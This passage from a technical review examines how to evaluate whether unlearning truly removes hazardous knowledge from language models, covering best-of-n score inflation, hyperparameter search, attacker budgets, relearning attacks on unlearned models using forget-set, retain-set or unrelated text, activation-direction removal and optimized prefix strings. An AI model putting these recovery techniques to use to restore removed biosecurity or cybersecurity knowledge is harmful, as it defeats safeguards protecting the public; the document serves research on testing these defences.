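Repeated runs of the same attack give different scores, as the re-test of TAR showed, so a tester who reports only the best run will tend to report a higher number after more runs. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, worked out how much higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n runs is

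μ + σ × c(n)

where c(5) is about 1.16 and c(10) about 1.54. The same calculation gives 2.16 for forty trials and 2.25 for fifty.

The table applies this to three invented cases. In the first, an attack brings an unlearned model's average WMDP score to 40%, with a standard deviation of five points between trials. In the other two, the model has really lost the knowledge and guesses afresh on four-option questions after every attack. All the variation between trials is then sampling error, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points if the test has 1,300 questions and 3.5 points if it has 150.

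| Trials | Attack with a mean of 40% | Pure guessing, 1,300 questions | Pure guessing, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| 40 | 50.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 51.2% | 27.7% | 33.0% |

Going from one trial to ten adds almost eight points in the first case, while going from forty to fifty adds less than half a point. The 2022 and 2026 budgets are therefore practically the same in this respect, but a test with a single trial differs greatly from both.

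In the last column, a model with no trace of the knowledge appears to have recovered almost eight points because the tester chooses the best trial on the same questions that supply the final score. The real effect would usually be smaller, since attacks that start from the same weights tend to get the same questions right by luck. The tester can avoid it by choosing the best trial on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Bajgar and colleagues show that the expected final score is then μ + ρσ × c(n), where μ and σ describe the scores on the second set and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For pure guessing, ρ is zero, so the chosen trial scores 25% on average however many trials there were. If ρ is 0.5 in the first case, the expected score for the best of forty is 45.4% instead of 50.8%.

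Hossain and colleagues use the same StrongREJECT measure to choose attack settings and to report results, so their scores probably contain some of this inflation. The inflation is unlikely to explain the main result, since the best attack raised every model's score far above its level before the attack. It could account for small differences between models, many of which they say may not be statistically significant.

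Attack scores often don't follow a normal distribution, though. An attack on a brittle defence may fail outright or succeed almost completely. Suppose one trial in five brings a model back to 65% and the others leave it at 28%. The expected best score is 35% after one trial, 53% after five, 61% after ten and almost 65% after forty. This model will most likely pass a test that stops after one trial and almost certainly fail one that runs forty.

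A single number can't show this, so testers should publish the whole curve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a way to calculate it without extra runs. If F(v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored less than v, then

expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ)

"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) compared two text classifiers, trying fifty random hyperparameter settings for each. Logistic regression, the simpler one, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten trials, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. The ranking of two unlearning methods could easily depend on the attacker's budget in the same way, with one more robust when the attacker tries three settings and the other when the attacker tries thirty.

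Dodge and colleagues make no claims about budgets larger than the number of trials run. Their formula also assumes that each trial's settings are drawn independently and at random. Both searches described above choose later settings based on earlier results, which finds good attacks sooner but means that the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. The estimates can also be noisy. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares several ways of calculating the curve. The unbiased estimator ranked the worse of two models first more often than the slightly biased ones did, because its estimates vary more.

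### Where the search looks

More trials help only if the range of settings contains an attack that works. In the revised version of TamperBench, learning rates range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The search also chooses among six step counts from 16 to 1,024, two learning-rate schedules, three formats for the training conversations and, for LoRA, four sizes of the added matrices.

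Suppose an attack works only if the learning rate falls within a particular twofold range, such as 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a tenth of the search range on a logarithmic scale. Five random trials would have a 41% chance of hitting it, and forty would have a more than 98% chance. If the attack also needs a particular number of steps and conversation format, the chance that forty random trials find it drops to 20%. A program that learns from earlier trials should do better, but only if near misses score higher than complete failures, so it has little to learn from when a defence makes almost every setting fail in the same way.

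The revised TamperBench search doesn't vary the length of the warm-up, although the software supports warm-ups. Qi and colleagues needed a long warm-up to break TAR reliably, and this search would never test one, however many trials it ran. The lowest learning rates in the range might make the start of training similarly gentle, so the search could still succeed without a long warm-up.

Widening the range also has a drawback, because the same number of trials must cover more settings. Hossain and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three searches of seventy LoRA trials each. The standard search, with 64 harmful examples and the AdamW optimizer, reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63. Allowing two other optimizers gave no improvement, and the best trials still used AdamW. Raising the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 brought the best score to about 0.7. In this case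 more data helped the attacker more than a wider search did, so a wider search can't make up for too little data.

A search helps when good settings differ between attack types, as they do for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In TamperBench, harmful LoRA fine-tuning did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, and it preserved general ability at least as well.

### Who pays for the failed trials

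If an attacker needs forty trials to find settings that work, it seems natural to count all forty toward the attacker's budget. Dodge and colleagues use the trial as the basic unit of an experiment's budget and note that it usually converts easily into processor hours or money. They also show that a report that describes only the best trial can leave out a lot of computation. For one published result, they estimated that the search had taken about 18 days of processor time, which the paper hadn't mentioned.

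If each trial uses the same amount of compute and succeeds with probability q, an attacker who stops at the first success runs 1/q trials on average. That is five trials for the brittle defence above, where one trial in five works. Counting the failed trials gives a defence credit for making attacks unreliable, even if it can't stop the best attack.

The credit may not last, however. Once someone has found settings that work against a published model, they can post them online, and everyone else then needs only one run. If they post the attacked weights, everyone else only needs to download them. The settings keep working because the developer can't change copies of the model that people already have. Even the first attacker may use less compute than the full search would take, for example by stopping runs early when they are clearly failing.

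For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, the compute used in the single successful run is therefore the safer figure, since most attackers would need only that much. The compute used in the whole search is still worth reporting because it estimates what the first attacker needs. It matters more for a model whose weights stay private, because the attacker may have to use the developer's own fine-tuning service, where a long series of failed attacks costs money and could attract attention.

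Counting failed trials makes little difference when the attacker's compute is compared with pretraining. In the invented 7-billion-parameter example, it raises the attacker's share from 0.0016% to 0.066%. It can matter a great deal when the comparison is with a reference model. Suppose an unlearned model and a reference model both reach the same score in a run of 500 steps, but the tester needed forty trials to find good settings for the first and only five for the second. The successful runs use the same compute, but if every trial counts, the unlearned model takes eight times as much. By that measure, the defence has made relearning harder than learning from scratch, at least until somebody publishes the settings. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same search, as they did in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the measured difference may reflect how thoroughly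 the tester searched for each model's settings.

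## Attacks that use a few related or unrelated texts

An attacker needs text to train on, no matter how many trials they can run. Training on the removed material is usually the strongest attack, but that text is the hardest to get, and a model can learn the answers from it. Several teams have therefore treated access to data as the main limit on the attacker, and their tests use four kinds of text.

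| Text | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the forget set | A leak, or a published copy | Facts about one of an author's books, when the test asks about the others |
| Public text on the subject | The name of the subject and a search engine | General articles on influenza |
| Retain-set text | The developer's own data, or a good guess at it | Passages of ordinary biology |
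| Unrelated text | Nothing in particular | School mathematics problems |

Someone in the last row may not be an attacker. A company that downloads an unlearned model and trains it to solve mathematics problems could bring back hazardous knowledge without meaning to. Harmless text also matters when customers can train a model only through the developer's fine-tuning service, because the developer can refuse to train on papers about pathogens but has little reason to refuse algebra exercises.

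The rows run from most to least privileged access, which isn't always the order of usefulness. In particular, the "retain set" is ordinary biology in one of the studies below, Wikipedia articles in another and 49,500 photographs in a third.

### Recovering answers that the text does not contain

In these attacks, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) allows the relearning text to touch on the subject of a test question but not to contain its answer. An earlier test had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, although those books directly answer some of the test's questions, such as who Harry's friends are. In the 2024 paper, the attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set.

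Their cleanest experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They took a Phi-1.5 model trained on TOFU and removed ten authors by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget text less likely. The attacker then trained the unlearned model on question-answer pairs that mention only one book by each author, and asked it for the others. For example, after training on text that mentioned "Promise by the Seine", the model had to name the same author's "Le Petit Sultan". Against a model unlearned for 30 steps, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 30 relearning steps with a batch size of eight. Its success rate passed 70% against more lightly unlearned versions.

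With more training, the attack's success rate fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. At 48 steps, the model answered the question above with "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled copy of the title it had been training on. A tester who scores the model only at the end of a long run could miss a recovery of unlearned knowledge halfway through. Scoring the model after every pass through the data, as Deeb and Roger do, avoids this.

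As a control, Hu and colleagues also trained the original Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU, on the relearning text alone. Its output included none of the missing book titles. A title like "Le Petit Sultan" is very hard to guess, so even one recovered title is good evidence that the unlearned model still retained it. The percentages are rough because there were only ten authors, so the gap between 40% and 30% may be a single author.

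A second experiment used Llama-2-7B and the Harry Potter novels. The attacker trained on one book without the sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger", then asked ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. The unlearned model's answer to one of them was "Emily". After 400 training steps the answer was the right name, and after 1,600 steps it was "Dolores Umbridge".

For the attack with public text, the team picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general knowledge around each. They fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs for one or two passes, asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. The score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2. Versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with LoRA scored between 1 and 1.7 before the attack and just over 5 after it, compared with 5.9 for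 the original model.

These scores are harder to interpret than the TOFU titles because part of the rise could be recovered fluency. The grader rewards relevant, well-written replies, and the unlearned model had been producing strings of broken words, which training on any decent English might partly repair. The choice of measure also mattered for RMU, where Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the subject. The attack on RMU worked much better when the attacker knew which layer the method had altered, so results can also depend on what the attacker knows about the defence.

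To compare kinds of text directly in a toy example, the team trained a Llama-2-7B model to memorise lists of common English names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, fine-tuned it on various texts, and counted how often it produced the pair again.

| Relearning text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The name lists, each cut off at "Anthony" | 100% |
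| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The successful attacks worked without showing the model "Mark" after "Anthony". Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the link between them in place, so when further training made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likelier too. The attack worked better on stronger links. After 17 steps on the cut-off lists, the success rate was 100% for pairs that had occurred seven times in the memorised text, 23% for those that had occurred three times, and zero for those that had occurred once. Related text may therefore restore facts that were repeated often in training but not those that appeared only once or twice, even if some trace of them remains.

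### Ten samples of ordinary biology

The attacks in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used very little text. The team tested Zephyr-7B after treatment with RMU, NPO (negative preference optimization, a method related to gradient ascent but more controlled) or DPO (a standard method, used here to train the model to refuse). They fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before treatment, the model scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP.

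| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After ten retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% for RMU to five retain-set samples, but Łucki and colleagues themselves attribute it to five forget-set samples. The mistake changes little, since ten retain-set samples did almost as well.

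The attack also used very little compute. It trained on ten samples, one per batch, for three passes, which makes 30 steps. With at most 1,024 tokens per sample, it processed no more than 31,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the 33 million in the hypothetical 1,000-step attack described earlier. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points.

The ten samples come from WMDP's retain set for biology, so they cover biology that isn't dangerous and are more closely related to the unlearned material than the abstract's word "unrelated" suggests. For NPO and DPO, the team also had GPT-4 rewrite the text as multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test. A model trained to refuse such questions may need only a few answered examples to stop refusing. This second problem doesn't affect the RMU result, where the attacker trained on plain passages.

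All three models fully regained their lost accuracy when attacked with 1,000 retain-set samples. With ten samples, NPO looked like the best of the three, regaining about two thirds of the lost accuracy while RMU regained over nine tenths. Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO's resistance to their attacks. A tester who stopped at ten samples might have concluded that NPO had erased a third of the knowledge. The larger attack is less clean as evidence, since a thousand biology questions with answers could teach some biology and exam technique, but it makes that conclusion hard to defend.

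Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without any training. They compared the internal signals of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which they differed at each layer, and removed that direction while the unlearned model ran. This brought RMU to 64.7%. That version requires the original model, but they still reached 52.5% or 54.6% with directions calculated from the unlearned model alone, depending on the harmless text they used for comparison. This attack could not have taught the model biology, so its agreement with the ten-sample result is better evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge than either experiment alone.

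### Retain-set training with a reference model

Most of these language-model experiments lack a reference model that never saw the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) got one in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and the retain set was everything else.

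A reference model trained without the 500 pictures in the forget set recognised slightly under half of them. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on these pictures to about the same level, which suggested successful unlearning. The team then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. For some methods, accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not change the reference model's accuracy.

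Relative to the original training, the attacker used far more compute than is usual in language-model tests. The original training took 300 passes through the data and the usual attack took ten, or about 3% as much. In one experiment the attack also ran for 300 passes. No amount of training on the other pictures taught the reference model to recognise the missing ones, so even with this budget the attacker was not simply teaching the model again.

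The comparison works only for unusual pictures. A reference model that has never seen a typical aeroplane picture from the forget set will recognise it anyway, so its accuracy starts near 100% and there is nothing to recover. Similarly, in language tests, a correct answer to a WMDP question doesn't show that unlearning failed if the question can be answered from ordinary biology.

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with pictures that the model had never trained on. Recovery was somewhat weaker, especially when the attacker had few or no forgotten pictures to add. An attacker who has the developer's training data may therefore do a little better than one with similar data from elsewhere.

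Methods that moved the weights further from the original model generally resisted attacks better but lost some accuracy on ordinary test pictures. One of them adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Unsurprisingly, it resists an attacker who trains on the retain set again, since anything this training could revive could already have returned during the method's own training. It also did better than earlier methods when the attacker had 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, which is stronger evidence of robustness. TAR, adapted for images, added no resistance.

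The result may not carry over fully to hazardous knowledge. Triantafillou and Humayun's team call removing 500 specific pictures "untraining", and it has an exact standard of success. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that nobody can define "knowledge needed to make a bioweapon" that precisely, or list every training document that contributed to it.

### When the choice of data reverses a ranking

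Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* that the choice of attack text doesn't affect all unlearning methods equally, so a comparison of two methods' robustness can depend on the text used. They applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each resulting model with samples from the forget set and with three unrelated tasks: school mathematics, judging whether a review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

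Methods such as NPO, which push the model's predictions on the forget text away from the original ones, generally withstood training on the forget set better than methods such as RMU, which scramble internal signals. Training on unrelated tasks could reverse this order, with RMU holding up better than NPO on multiple-choice accuracy. Among the refusal-based methods, the model trained to refuse with DPO was the most robust to training on unrelated tasks, but not consistently the most robust to training on the forget set.

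The forget-set attack ran for 100 steps with batches of 4, or 400 samples, while the attack that trained on unrelated text ran for 250 steps with batches of 32, or 8,000 samples. Forget-set training still did more damage overall, so the difference in sample counts can't explain its advantage. The difference could affect the reversal between NPO and RMU, because nobody knows how they would compare after 400 unrelated samples.

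A likely explanation is that the two methods fail in different ways. Fan and colleagues found that NPO lowers the scores of all four answer letters together and gives meaningless tokens the highest scores. Training on almost any task with sensible answers might repair that. RMU disturbs the model mainly when it processes hazardous text, so training on mathematics problems may leave the disturbance intact. This would also fit Łucki and colleagues' results, in which training on ordinary biology passages undid RMU more easily than NPO. Biology may be close enough to the hazardous text to set off RMU's disturbance, which training then removes. This explanation remains a guess because the two studies used different models and different versions of NPO.

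The reversal needs replication, because Fan and colleagues report it for only one pair of methods, on one measure, and ran both attacks at a single learning rate. NPO had also damaged the model more, leaving it at 46% on MMLU against 60% for RMU, which could account for some of its resistance to the attack with the forget set. In the test with unrelated tasks, a version of NPO designed to survive later fine-tuning had an advantage because it had used the same mathematics problems, GSM8K, during unlearning.

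Anyone claiming that one unlearning method is more robust than another should state which text the attacker used. Tests that use only unrelated tasks would poorly predict how well a model resists a deliberate attack. If a test uses only the forget set, it could miss a model that regains the unlearned knowledge when a user trains it on arithmetic without intending an attack. Other tests mix forget and retain data in one attack, which makes it harder to tell what each contributes.

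### Checking that the text lacks the answers

The value of all these results depends on the relearning text being as uninformative as the testers claim. When the answer is a name, removing every sentence that contains it is an easy and reliable way to keep the answer out of the text. This works much less well when the answer is a biological mechanism, which a text can describe in many ways.

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave out the answers. Some passages still contained them, so they used a language model to filter those passages out. However, GPT-4 wrote the text with access to the test questions, so the text is probably about as close to the answers as it can be without stating them. A filter for answers may also miss clues that rule out two of the four options. Hu and colleagues removed the options in their own test, which makes such clues less useful.

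Łucki and colleagues rely more on the source of the data, describing the retain set as disjoint by definition from the knowledge they test. This kind of definition can fail in practice. The TAR team found that their own retain data contained much of what they wanted to remove. Such overlap hardly matters with ten samples, because ten passages can't hold many answers, but it might matter with a thousand.

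Training a reference model on the same text is a better check than reading it. If both models start at about the same score and get the same training,

recovered knowledge ≈ gain of the unlearned model − gain of the reference model

The subtraction removes the effects of leaked answers, clues and exam technique without anyone having to find them. It is only approximate, because an unlearned model may also gain by recovering fluency that the reference model never lost. The control is easy to build for invented authors but hard for biology, since any capable language model has been trained on a good deal of biology. However, researchers have since trained models on filtered data and tested them with WikiText. Deeb and Roger limit overlap in another way, by retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others that are independent of them.

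### Why recovery says more than failure

Recovery and failure don't carry equal weight, and a little probability shows why. Let K mean that the knowledge is still in the weights, and R that the attack recovers it. A recovery multiplies the odds of K by

P(R | K) / P(R | not K)

and a failure multiplies them by

(1 − P(R | K)) / (1 − P(R | not K))

Suppose the attack finds hidden knowledge 60% of the time and produces a false recovery 2% of the time, because the text reveals almost nothing. These numbers and the starting point of even odds are invented.

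| Test | Chance of K after a recovery | Chance of K after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 97% | 29% |
| Leaky text, with 30% false recoveries | 67% | 36% |
| Stronger attack, which finds 95% of hidden knowledge | 98% | 5% |

In the first row, recovery is almost conclusive evidence that the knowledge is there, but after a failure there is still almost a one in three chance that it is. Recovery is poor evidence when the text is leaky. In the last row, a larger budget of steps and trials makes failure far more informative and hardly changes how strong the evidence from recovery is. That holds only if the extra training doesn't also raise the rate of false recoveries.

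There is no basis for claiming that any of the attacks above finds 95% of hidden knowledge in general. Retraining on ten samples recovered two thirds of the accuracy lost to NPO, and retraining on a thousand recovered all of it. In the toy example, 7 steps on the right text recovered the pair of names 8% of the time, and 17 steps recovered it every time. In most models, Fan and colleagues recovered more knowledge by attacking with the forget set than with unrelated tasks. In each case, using only the weaker attack would have made knowledge seem gone when it was still there.

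A model can sometimes work out a forgotten answer from knowledge it was supposed to keep, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn against counting every such answer as a failure of unlearning. Such reasoning could explain a few extra correct answers on WMDP, but it can't easily explain a jump from 30% to 62% after ten passages of biology. Unless unlearning had also suppressed the model's general knowledge of biology, the model could have reasoned from that knowledge before the attack too.

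## Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger split the forget set so that the attacker can train on forgotten facts without seeing the answers to the test. The developer unlearns the whole set, the attacker trains the unlearned model on one part, T, and the tester asks only about the other part, V. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

Training on T can restore the answers to V if unlearning has given the model a general tendency not to answer. The training removes this tendency for V as well as T, because the developer treated both in the same way. If unlearning erased V, the model can relearn all of T and still have to guess the answers to V.

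### Why independent facts allow more training

The facts in T must not help anyone work out the facts in V. More precisely, the answers in V should have negligible mutual information with T, given everything else the model trained on. Two of Deeb and Roger's examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Training a model on the Pac-Man fact, however many times, wouldn't teach it anything about the Spanish monarchy.

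When the attack text overlaps with the test questions, a tester has to keep the attack small. With independent facts, extra training on T can damage the model but can't teach it V. The tester is therefore free to look for the strongest attack available, and the developer's aim becomes

minimise over unlearning methods: maximum over attacks of the average accuracy on V

where the attacker has only T and the unlearned weights, and the average is over different ways of splitting the facts.

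Independent facts are hard to find in quantity. Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten broad subject categories | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

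WMDP needed the most work because the original has near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and families of questions that test one skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger filtered it aggressively, from 3,260 questions to 785, and say most of the discarded questions were probably fine. For MMLU, they separated T and V by subject, so the attacker trains on four categories and the tester asks about a fifth.

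Each dataset has five splits of 157 questions. Four splits form T, the attacker's 628 questions, and the fifth is V. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The attacker used the search described earlier (six learning rates, with a score after each of six passes through T). The team ran each experiment with two choices of V and averaged the results.

Six passes through 628 questions is far more training than the ten biology passages that undid RMU, but it is still a small attack. At perhaps 100 tokens per question, one run processes under 400,000 tokens, about a ninetieth of the hypothetical 1,000-step attack from the first section. Deeb and Roger call it "medium-scale". They could have run a much larger attack because the facts used for retraining are independent of those used for testing.

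### The recovery rate

They summarise each attack with one number:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The original model gets the same training because training on exam questions can raise any model's score a little. In an invented example, the original scores 65% on V after the training, and an unlearned model scores 30% before it and 59% after. The recovery rate is 59 ÷ 65, or 91%.

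A model with no knowledge of V would still have a recovery rate of 38% in this example, though, because guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. Measured from the guessing level instead, the attack recovered (59 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25), or 85%, of the accuracy that could be recovered. The recovery rate therefore makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is, and the distortion is largest for the methods that work best. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error at up to 5.5 percentage points for each accuracy, which would move the recovery rate in the example by about eight points.

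Later papers use the same name for other quantities. *Layered Unlearning*, discussed below, divides the accuracy that one unlearned model regains by the accuracy that another regains, so a rate of 100% means only that both regain the same amount. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy before the attack from accuracy after it, which would give 29 points in the example. Subtraction makes methods that hardly unlearn anything look robust, as in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. These numbers can't be compared across papers without the accuracies used to calculate them.

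### Pretrained facts come back, fine-tuned ones may not

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answer. Gradient difference trains the model to make the forget text less likely while training it as usual on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on false versions of each fact. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

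On all three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On Years, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on the retain set to 25%, training on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates, so those facts were apparently still in the model.

The result differed on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to the lowest value the measure can take. In a related experiment, the model scored 98% on these birthdays before unlearning, and guessing would give a recovery rate of about 26% relative to that score.

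There are two explanations. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer may have removed the birthdays, because fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training easily reverses. Deeb and Roger lean towards this explanation. Or each birthday may still be in the model but hidden separately, so restoring those in T would not restore those in V. Deeb and Roger accept that their attack could miss knowledge hidden in this way.

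To test the second possibility, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning never changed the layers that had learned the birthdays, so the knowledge was certainly still there. They used other people's birthdays from the same dataset as the retain set, so that the model would hide individual birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35% and left it at 82% on the others. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The attack can therefore undo quite selective hiding, at least when all of it happens in the same layers, which makes real removal the more likely explanation for the main result.

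An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, that training on T did recover the birthdays. The first Random Birthdays dataset accidentally contained some names twice, with different years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, the team fixed the dataset, and the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. The team doesn't explain how the duplicates produced the recovery. The verdict can depend heavily on a flaw in the facts that nobody would notice by looking at the final scores.

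Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more effective than it would be against knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers mostly want to remove. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge for this reason. The evidence comes from one dataset, and it doesn't show that fine-tuned facts always disappear. RMU failed to remove the birthdays, and Hu and colleagues recovered TOFU book titles from a model unlearned by gradient ascent. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* describes Random Birthdays as ideal for unlearning tasks because its content is random. Randomness makes the facts independent, but the model still learns them through fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

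### What a step count leaves out

An older way to test unlearning is to train the model on the removed facts themselves and count the steps until it can state them again. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no baseline. Suppose an unlearned model recovers the facts after 200 steps. If a model never trained on them would need 2,000, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If that model would also need 200, the attack may have taught everything from scratch. A defence that slows fine-tuning could also raise the unlearned model's count to 2,000 while leaving every fact in the weights.

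*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a step count with no such baseline, and compares the retrained models with the original, which had never lost the knowledge. Full fine-tuning restored nearly all of Zephyr-7B's biosecurity performance within 200 steps, whether the model had been through RMU or either of two other methods. The step count helps a developer judge how little training an attacker needs, but it alone doesn't show whether the three methods hid the knowledge or removed it.

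A tester can correct the count of training steps by comparing it with the count for a reference model given the same training, where one exists. Splitting the facts removes the need for a count, because if the knowledge is gone, accuracy on the held-out facts V should not rise after any number of steps.

The split can't help when the facts to be removed are connected. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies models that store facts as links between people, places and other entities and use known links to predict missing ones. A model retrained without the forgotten facts partly recovers them during later training on other facts, because it can infer them. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the recovery beyond that of the retrained model. One unlearning method they tested looked almost as good as retraining at first, but later training on facts outside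 the forget set brought back about as much as the method had removed, even after this subtraction.

Unlearning of skills is even harder to test. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has unlearned how to program, for instance, because it is hard to divide programming into parts so that retraining a model on one doesn't teach it the others.

### Information that the test puts in

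Feng and colleagues criticize relearning tests for more than overlap between the two sets of questions. They argue that several common tests add new information to the model and then count it as information the model failed to forget. Their main evidence about fine-tuning, described in the first section, is that training on some TOFU questions raised Phi-1.5's accuracy on others, although the model had not previously been trained on the benchmark. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a similar result for free-form answers. A model trained on TOFU without the forget set still correctly answered a considerable share of the forget-set questions, probably because TOFU's invented authors resemble one another.

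Feng and colleagues also found a possible leak in attacks that don't change the weights. One such attack searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues used it to reach nearly 55% on the biology part of WMDP. Storing the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could, in principle, encode those answers itself.

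The real requirement is even smaller, since guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough to raise accuracy from there to 55%. But this shows only that the answers would fit in the string. The search for the string used fewer than ten questions. It also used the original model, which can answer the questions, but only to keep the unlearned model's internal signals close to the original's. It's hard to see how hundreds of specific answers could have got into the string that way.

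Feng and colleagues wanted to show that a string can carry answers, so they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. They then used seven questions to search for a string that worked on this model. When they put that string in front of the biology questions and gave them to the original model, which hadn't memorised them, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpreted this as knowledge passing through the string, but the string might instead have made a small model better at exam questions in general. Testing a second string, optimised on a model that hadn't memorised the questions, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

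They conclude from these results that a test should not make it possible to add information to the unlearned model, a principle they call minimal information injection. Deeb and Roger's split satisfies the most important part of this principle, because none of the 628 answers in the attack text is an answer to V.

The split also provides a concrete argument against the information cap that Feng and colleagues propose. At two bits per question, the answers in T amount to 1,256 bits, nearly as much as the string would need. A cap would treat the two attacks alike, although an answer key would consist entirely of information relevant to the test and T's answers contain none.

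The split does less to address the TOFU result, where the practice and test questions were also about different people. Exam questions on unrelated subjects can still share patterns, such as a correct option that tends to be longer than the wrong ones. Testers therefore need to measure whether the questions are independent, even when the facts are.

For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, which is about what luck would produce. If 36 results were all independent guesses, the best would be expected to reach between 30% and 32%, depending on whether the score came from one split or the average of two. Deeb and Roger had no model that was ignorant of the facts in the other three datasets, so shared patterns could account for some of the recovery there. Shared patterns are unlikely to account for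 most of it, because exact dates give few clues to a model that has lost them, and the attack questions in the MMLU test came from different subjects.

### Exam questions or running prose

The format of the training text and of the test also affects how much knowledge an attack appears to recover. A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D or of the four answers written out. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks tended to restore the original accuracy when scored on the letters but not when scored on the written-out answers, particularly for NPO. The 100-token string gave 53.9% when they compared letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

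They conclude that such attacks may overstate how much knowledge remains in the model. Whether they do depends on the purpose of the test. If a model picks the right letter far more often than chance, and neither the attack text nor the wording of the options supplies the information it needs, that information must come from the weights. Its accuracy is then good evidence that unlearning failed to remove the knowledge, but poor evidence that the attacked model would be useful to anyone, because a person seeking help with a dangerous procedure needs an explanation and won't supply four options to choose from.

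A cautious developer would test several formats and report the worst result. Feng and colleagues recommend a table of scores across formats, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a worst case across direct, indirect and reversed forms of its questions.

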